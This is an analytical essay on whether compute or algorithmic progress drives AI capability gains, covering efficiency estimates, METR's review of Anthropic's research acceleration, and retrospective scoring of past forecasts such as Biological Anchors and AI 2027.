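| | Original compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
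| Old algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| New algorithm | 12 | 25 |

More compute alone raises capability by 5 points, and the new algorithm alone raises it by 2. A developer with both gains 15 points, 8 more than the separate gains combined. An analyst who adds compute first will therefore credit 10 points to the algorithm, while one who adds the algorithm first will credit 13 points to compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some innovations save more compute in large models than in small ones. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so some of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas may have come from using a few ideas at ever larger scale.

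OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's forum thread that was still active in late 2026. Each company may have sped up when it began to use RL on a large scale. If so, neither compute nor time alone explains the change, since Anthropic's compute was growing quickly before its progress sped up. But the data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

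Stronger evidence would come from a change in compute unrelated to a lab's ideas or hiring. Suppose a permit freeze delayed one lab's data center by a year. If compute is a major cause of progress, that lab should fall behind its competitors after some months, even if its researchers kept working as before. If it kept pace, compute would look more like something that grows alongside progress than a major cause of it. The Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP don't provide this test, because Anthropic's compute for experiments was growing quickly at the same time. A worldwide slowdown in chip deliveries around 2028 would be closer to such a test, provided that labs kept hiring and didn't compensate by taking chips from other users.

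## How much do better algorithms change the picture?

Estimates of annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Over three years, even the lower part of that range creates more uncertainty about future models than the gap between cautious and optimistic chip forecasts does.

"Algorithms" here is a loose label for a model's design, the way developers train it, and often better training data.

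### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and track the least training compute that reaches it. Suppose the first model to reach some score used 10²⁵ FLOP, and 18 months later another model matched it with 10²⁴ (made-up numbers). The compute needed fell tenfold in a year and a half, so the yearly gain is:

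10^(12 ÷ 18) ≈ 4.6

At that rate, the compute needed halves every five and a half months. When there are more models to compare, researchers keep only those that set a new low for compute, plot the logarithm of compute against release date, and fit a line.

The effect of better algorithms depends on how capability is measured, because pretraining loss and benchmark scores can improve at different speeds. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR found that the rise in OpenAI's capability scores has sped up far less in 2026 than the fall in its pretraining loss.

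### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold

The standard estimate comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Using data from 2012 to 2023, Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used their combined benchmark scores instead and estimated that it fell about sixfold a year.

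Their scaling results show how uncertain that figure is. At the average slope of 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute, larger training runs supplied about 0.25 of the frontier's 0.55 units of yearly progress. Better algorithms would then have supplied the other 0.30, as much as this increase in compute:

10^(0.30 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 5.9

The lowest slope for any one family of Llama models would give a yearly gain of about 20-fold, and the highest would give 3.5-fold.

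The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included training after pretraining. It found that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives two more figures. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, up from his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *Price of Progress* (2025) that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, running a model of a given quality became about three times as efficient each year.

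| Estimate | Data | What takes less compute | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Pretraining to a fixed level | 3× |
| Gundlach, 2025 | Open models | Running a model of fixed quality | 3× |
| Amodei, 2025 | Personal guess | Training at the frontier | 4× |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 179 models | Training to a fixed capability score | 6× |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 2023–2025 | Catching up with an existing level | 16–60× |

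### Why catching up looks so fast

A developer that is catching up knows that the level is attainable, may know some of the methods, and can distill a stronger model without counting that model's training compute. Leaders lack these advantages, so the 16-fold to 60-fold range is a poor guide to how fast they will improve.

Critics also found problems with the calculation. The analysis fitted a separate line at each of twelve score levels, and the yearly gains ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of the twelve slopes, so a few extreme slopes can pull it up. The median is 16-fold. Some lines start with models such as Grok 3, whose developer is widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

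Other problems are harder to correct. The data leave out many closed models because outsiders can't estimate their training compute. If OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier with less compute, as seems plausible, the true line is flatter. Newer models may also score higher because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Reasoning models use more of their compute after training, so a fall in training compute can overstate the fall in total compute.

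These objections weaken the 60-fold figure much more than they weaken the claim that catching up is faster than threefold a year. One critic of the method still predicted a drop of about 13-fold over the following year, and MIRI forecast a 20-fold drop, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

A 16-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency would greatly affect who can build capable models. After three years, a level of capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s could do that much 16-bit computation in a week.

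### Chips and algorithms over three years

The threefold and sixfold estimates are better suited to forecasting the frontier. The table shows how much effective compute would grow over three years if training compute grew as fast as the chip stock.

| | No algorithmic gain | 3× a year (27× in total) | 6× a year (216× in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 1.7× a year | 4.9× | 133× | 1,061× |
| Chips grow 2.5× a year | 15.6× | 422× | 3,375× |

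Effective compute is 3.2 times as large under the higher chip forecast as under the lower one, and 8 times as large under the higher efficiency estimate as under the lower one. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds roughly 10 ECI points, so the uncertainty about chips amounts to about 5 points and the uncertainty about algorithms to about 9. The top ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so these differences represent about four and eight months of progress.

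The table is useful for comparing the two uncertainties, but it is not a forecast of the frontier. Training compute need not grow with the chip stock. Most Claude models of 2026, for example, came from small training runs. The efficiency estimates also measure the compute needed to match existing capability levels, and a method that reduces this compute may do little to reach a new level. Distillation, for example, mostly brings a small model closer to its teacher model.

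Multiplying chip growth by algorithmic gains can also count the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose utilization falls from 60% to 40% when it links more chips together. If its engineers get utilization back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But a forecaster who assumed constant utilization has already counted that gain as part of the growth in chips.

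Number formats cause a similar problem. If a developer learns to train in 8 bits instead of 16, each chip does about twice as much useful work, but a forecast in H100e is already based on the faster 8-bit speed.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Earlier work estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much compute each had saved. Together with savings reported in other papers, these tests accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

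Most of the missing gain came from a switch around 2018, when developers replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Following Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 advice to use more training data for each parameter also saves more compute in larger runs. Five other well-known improvements, including a better way to split text into tokens, gave a combined gain of less than 1.5-fold.

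Scaling laws show how an old idea can keep producing new gains. Suppose the reducible loss is A·C^(−a) with the old algorithm and B·C^(−b) with the new one, and b is larger than a. To match a new-algorithm run that uses C FLOP, the old algorithm needs a larger amount, C′:

A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the efficiency gain:

C′ / C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so each tenfold increase in compute makes it about 1.6 times as large. A thousandfold increase makes it about four times as large, even if nobody has a new idea. An analyst who compares models over time would count this growth as algorithmic progress.

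Part of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency came from scaling up compute quickly, so a chip forecaster who multiplies the historical rate of efficiency growth by a lower rate of compute growth is too optimistic.

Small models provide a rough check on estimates of algorithmic progress. Nanochat, a small language model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a drop of roughly 600-fold in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes about 6-fold of that to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to engineering. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold a year.

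The essay estimates that, excluding the Transformer and Hoffmann's correction, the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or around 30% a year. Its author says they have no experience training language models, and the split of nanochat's savings is a guess. The essay also barely covers reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress since 2024 and doesn't fit easily into a measure of pretraining efficiency.

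The best reply is that the size of the bias depends on how often a company measures its progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a 3.3-fold gain. If it tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, the old ones need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain.

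Davidson thinks companies measure their algorithms every few months, and compute grows only a little between tests, so the bias stays small. This is a good objection to applying the LSTM result directly to a lab's internal figures. But even a small bias compounds over several years. In Davidson's example, 3.3-fold a year becomes 37-fold over three years, while 2.5-fold a year becomes 16-fold. Nobody outside the labs knows the real numbers, and Davidson asks companies to publish them.

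### Algorithmic progress needs experiments

Compute also affects algorithms through research, since developers have to test new ideas before they can use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If chips grow 2.5-fold a year rather than 1.7-fold, there will be 3.2 times as much compute after three years. If research compute differed by the same factor and labor were equal, software would then be improving about 1.7 times as fast (3.2^0.45).

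Chip growth and algorithmic progress are therefore likely to be either both slow or both fast. That makes the range of outcomes wider than if the two were independent. In the three-year table, it makes the 133-fold and 3,375-fold results more likely than the two in between.

The exponents are assumptions, though, and the link weakens if AI systems greatly increase the supply of research labor. When chips are scarce, a lab could also keep enough for its experiments by serving fewer customers.

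### Kaplan's judgment

Algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, according to 凤凰网's account of a December 2026 post by Kaplan. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for a single training run, as AI research became more productive. But compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

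Public data support that judgment. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most about five times as much training compute as GPT-4. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points, the extra compute accounts for no more than 7 points, while the frontier has risen by nearly 30 points since September 2024 alone.

The word "dominated" may be too strong, because much of that progress came from reinforcement learning, and a lab with few chips could not have run the experiments that made it work. Anthropic also has an interest in the argument. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in their frontier AI laws, and the company has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. Its disclosure is evidence that the current threshold misses capable models.

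### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI systems can do more of the research themselves, forecasts to 2028 that assume past rates of algorithmic progress may be too low. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's investigation of this possibility at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

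METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, seemed to come from AI helping with the research, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

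The main public evidence is Anthropic's AECI capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

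Unreleased internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. One could argue this from public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. By Anthropic's figures, its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the AECI, about 7 points above Fable 5.2.

### What Anthropic redacted

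The public can't check most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

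The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The AECI trend is public, so outsiders can still debate the factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the analysis behind METR's finding that no clear bottleneck would stop further acceleration is also missing. Even the people who saw everything were unsure, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

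Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. The agreement is only modest support because both estimates rest on Anthropic's data.

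### How much faster does research have to be?

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes more than a doubling in algorithmic progress. Effective compute grows through both algorithms and training compute. If s is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c is the growth rate of training compute, the old total is s + c. To double that total while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at:

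2(s + c) − c = 2s + c

The new rate is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If c is between s/2 and s, the multiple is 2.5 to 3, which is the range Cotra gives.

Researchers have to speed up more than algorithmic progress does. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises this to about 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

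These growth rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency had been improving threefold a year, growth 2.5 to 3 times as fast would mean 16-fold to 27-fold a year, and if it had been improving sixfold, 88-fold to 216-fold. Gains that large are a reason to doubt that AECI points convert so neatly into saved compute. Reinforcement learning can add many points without reducing the compute that pretraining needs.

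Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, as better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. But unless compute grows faster, AI's contribution to research has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace.

### Was it AI, or more compute?

Anthropic's speedup may instead be a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, like the one OpenAI seems to have had in 2024. nostalgebraist argues that AI agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's speedup, so they need not explain Anthropic's either. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's progress should follow a steeper but straight line if the boost was one-time, and bend further upward in 2027 if help from AI is growing.

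Tadepalli accepts that AI made researchers more productive but attributes much of the faster progress to chips. A lab whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both labor and research compute would double the pace of progress. Doubling labor alone would multiply the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so labor would account for only 46% of the increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

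This argument relies more on incentives than on records of how much compute Anthropic's researchers used. If it is right, the acceleration needs a growing supply of chips, and slower chip growth around 2028 would hold it back. If METR's 80% is closer to the truth, progress could stay fast for a while even if chip deliveries fell short of expectations. Monthly figures for Anthropic's research compute since 2024 would do much to settle the question.

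## How accurate have predictions of AI progress from compute been?

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year. Had that continued, the largest run of late 2026 would use at least 10,000 times as much compute as any run outsiders think has taken place. By contrast, the best-known attempt to forecast the date of transformative AI from compute probably put it too late.

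### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute behind well-known AI systems and found that the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. In yearly terms:

2^(12 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 11.5-fold growth

Most of this growth came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought it could continue for several more years, because the largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. But OpenAI also warned that cost would eventually limit growth and that past trends could not show when. It predicted only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the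 short term".

Even that cautious prediction was far off. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. OpenAI's own GPT-3, from 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero almost three years earlier.

### The forecast that the trend would break

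Carey (2018) had questioned how long such growth could last within two months of OpenAI's post, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. The fullest answer came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, predicted that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already. They gave three reasons:

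- **Cost.** At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than the whole US economy produces in a year by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, that would delay the crossing only until May 2027.
- **Chips.** By the end of 2025, one model would have needed every accelerator in every cloud data center for three years. A tenfold error in the number of chips would have moved this date by only a year, because at 3.4 months per doubling, demand grows tenfold in 11 months.
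- **Coordination.** Splitting the largest models across thousands of chips creates traffic jams as the chips exchange results.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend in training compute could not continue. On their trend line, the largest training run would have reached about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2021 and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP at the end of 2026. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would take around 30 years to do that much computation at 40% utilization.

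Their estimate for GPT-4 was also surprisingly good. They assumed it would be 100 times as large as GPT-3 and need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and used about half that.

They were less accurate about what would come next, expecting progress to depend much more on efficient algorithms and specialized applications than on massive increases in compute. The old growth rate had become unaffordable, but training compute kept growing at a slower rate of four- to fivefold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. General-purpose language models also stayed at the center of the field.

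### Scaling to 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* asked whether fourfold growth a year was technically possible until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's total, would probably be feasible by 2030. Each limit on its own would allow a different maximum:

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
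| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within a training run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030 implies one of about 3 × 10²⁷ at the start of 2027. The outside guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10²⁷, a little under half of that. But Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least 30 times less than the trend would suggest.

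This doesn't refute Epoch's study, which predicted what would be possible and left open whether companies would do it. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed 3 × 10²⁷ operations in about 50 days. As a forecast of typical frontier models, however, the study would have been badly wrong.

The study underestimated power supply, projecting about 30 gigawatts of US data-center capacity for AI by 2030. By the end of 2026, about 40 million H100e will probably be running. At 1,200 watts each, the 72% of them in the US would need around 35 gigawatts.

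Epoch AI's companion analysis, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, set a tighter limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for training runs of up to three months with present technology, because larger runs would spend too much of their time moving data. That is still about 15 times the guess for Mythos 5, so nobody has tested the limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later repeated that growth could continue to 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a break from the trend were a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates much of its own research.

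### Biological Anchors

Predicting the size of a training run is easier than predicting what the resulting model can do. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict both in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and estimated when the most expensive training run anyone would pay for would be large enough to produce it.

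The first step is to estimate how much compute that would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra had no direct evidence, so the report uses quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs by adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, assuming perhaps 10¹⁵ a second. The highest is the computation performed by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which are based on how much data a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power would need. These estimates differ mainly in how long the model must work before it gets feedback. Training takes far less compute if feedback comes after each second of work than if it comes after days.

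The report then compares two quantities that change every year:

affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

required compute = 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020

Transformative AI becomes affordable when the amount of compute a developer can afford exceeds the amount needed to train it. Because the 2020 requirement is so uncertain, the forecast gives a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050.

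The table compares Cotra's main assumptions for 2025 with later estimates. The spending and compute figures in the last column are Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4's training run, one of the largest known that year.

| Input | Assumed for 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | About $0.5 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | About 10¹⁸ |
| Compute of the largest run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
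| Algorithmic gain since 2020 | About 4-fold | About 240-fold, at 3-fold a year |

Cotra's compute forecast was very accurate, partly because two errors canceled out. The largest run cost less than expected, but each dollar bought more compute. The large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. The report assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, while the standard later estimate is that it falls by a factor of three every year. Scott Alexander's review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also identifies algorithmic progress as the main source of error.

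A rough calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed spending would double every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half. With algorithms improving at a similar pace, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, or almost 10¹⁰-fold over 25 years. If only the algorithmic rate changes, to threefold a year from 2020, the requirement in 2025 is 60 times lower than Cotra assumed, and effective compute then grows 5.6-fold a year. It reaches the requirement around 2036 instead of 2050. This calculation treats the report's wide range of requirements as a single number and ignores its limits on spending and algorithmic progress, so the size of the change is more informative than the date.

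In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040, partly because she lowered her threshold for what such AI would need to do. AI that could automate research might be enough to transform the world, and much of that work is programming, where a model can quickly test its code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in 2021 that the biological quantities were nearly irrelevant. He argued that evolution and brains use computation so differently from a computer program that the amounts they used are a poor guide to what a future algorithm would need. The size of the error about algorithmic progress supports his objection, since it is hard to set a fixed number for a requirement that falls threefold a year. But the report's broader prediction, that large neural networks trained with much more compute would become far more capable, has held up very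 well. Nobody can test the anchors themselves until transformative AI arrives.

### Scoring AI 2027

AI 2027 ties capabilities to compute more directly than Biological Anchors does, because it describes specific models and dates. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models that increasingly do its research. By March 2027, the company has an AI that codes better than any human. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought at publication that 2028 was more likely for such milestones, so a one-year delay would not by itself count against the authors' views.

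Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026. They judged that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the scenario's descriptions of AI in 2025 had proved accurate. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best score that August was 74.5%. If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace throughout, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028 rather than March 2027.

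The scenario was much less accurate about the compute used to train each model. Its 2025 model uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenBrain is building data centers to train one with 10²⁸. Some of the real models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶. By late 2026, no training run had reached the 10²⁸ FLOP that a reader might have treated as a warning of AI-driven research.

Dean was closer on the compute available to a leading company. The supplement projected that this would grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25-fold and the company's share of it growing 1.5-fold. OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. Companies had roughly as many chips as the scenario projected but used a much smaller fraction of them for any one training run than it projected.

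The most important capability prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year, and three times as fast in January 2027. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. It attributed 60% to 80% of that progress to algorithms, so algorithmic progress alone would be about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, well behind the scenario.

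By November the gap had narrowed or closed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. AI alone would then have made overall progress 1.8 times as fast. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, that would require algorithmic progress to be about 2 to 2.3 times as fast, which is in line with the scenario or slightly ahead of it. But the low end of METR's range is an overall speedup of 1.3 times, and the same calculation then gives algorithmic progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, far behind the scenario. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks at one company.

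In December 2025 the authors' new model put fully automated coding about three years later than their old one had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half. METR's finding suggests that the December model underestimated how much AI would help.

### Capabilities sped up while chip growth slowed

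A simple way to test whether chips drive capability is to compare recent growth in the two. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Meanwhile, growth in chip additions slowed. The table below combines the chip figures from earlier sections with ECI scores from Epoch AI's data and the November 2026 record of 174. The 2026 chip figure compares the first half of the year with the first half of 2025.

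| Year | Growth in chip additions | Top ECI score by year-end | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 118.6 | |
| 2023 | 5.9× | 126.2 | 7.6 |
| 2024 | 2.9× | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 2.6× | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 2026, to November | About 2.2× | 174 | 19 |

The pace of AI progress more than doubled after 2023, whereas a forecast based on the growth rate of chip sales would have predicted a slowdown. Progress may have accelerated again in 2026, when the record score rose by about 12 points between June and November, nearly as much as in all of 2025. However, five months is a short period, and each score has a margin of error of a few points.

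The first acceleration is well established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted scores left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

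The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so the speedup may be smaller in other kinds of work.

### Explanations that keep compute central

AI progress may lag behind chip sales, because chips sold in 2023 took months to install and the largest training runs usually last another three or four months. The 2023 surge in sales could therefore have produced the faster progress of 2024. If so, the slower growth of 2024 and 2025 should have slowed progress in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 gain was a little smaller, but the 2026 gain was the largest in the table.

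The leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The labs' faster growth explains why progress did not slow along with chip sales, but not why it sped up. ECI scores rise by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so doubling the pace of progress requires squaring compute's annual growth factor. A lab whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would have needed 16-fold growth, and no leading lab's total compute is known to have grown that fast for long.

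**Compute moved to reinforcement learning.** The compute used for reinforcement learning of reasoning models did grow that fast. It rose tenfold every three to five months, or at least 250-fold a year, from a tiny base. This fits both the timing of the first reasoning models and the gains in mathematics and programming. If this explanation is right, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a lab's compute, but there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

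**Unused compute.** *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI progressed in 2026 because it fixed a problem that had stopped it from scaling up pretraining for two years, while its stock of chips kept growing. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and began using the spare compute in larger and larger runs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster at the same time. The explanation is plausible, but gw pieced it together from public remarks and doesn't claim to have proved it.

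The UK's AI Security Institute found that models do better, and progress looks faster, when testers let them use more tokens. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, in which no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Part of the measured progress may therefore depend on how much inference compute testers allow.

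### Explanations that do not

Reasoning training was also a new method, and a small amount of it improved scores a lot. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, scores 133 on the ECI. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn it into DeepSeek-R1, released a month later, which scores almost 140. DeepSeek said that step cost about $300,000, compared with more than $5 million for V3. By the usual rule of 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the same gain would have taken four or five times V3's compute. R1 also beat GPT-4.5, a far larger model without reasoning training.

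Better data is another possible explanation for the sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they raised efficiency about 1.9-fold a year, which is too little to explain the doubling. The study also used only tiny models and tested only pretraining.

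Help from AI systems came too late to explain the 2024 acceleration, but it fits late 2025 and 2026 much better.

### What the evidence can separate

The most useful clue to the cause of the first acceleration is its timing at different companies. A worldwide surge in chip sales should have affected OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly the same time, but their progress sped up about a year apart, as nostalgebraist observed. A new training method would help each company only after that company adopted it. Together with DeepSeek-R1, this timing makes reasoning training the best explanation. Chips still mattered, because the labs had enough of them to expand that training very quickly once it worked.

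It is much harder to tell how much of the progress came from the method and how much from the compute used on it. A lab with the method but no spare chips would have made the first jump, as DeepSeek did, but probably could not have kept improving as quickly. Using the chips without the method would have produced something like GPT-4.5.

The faster progress of 2026 has at least two plausible explanations, with different implications for future progress. If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up its spare compute and backlog of ideas. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research, the loss could keep falling quickly even if the chip fleet grows no faster than before.
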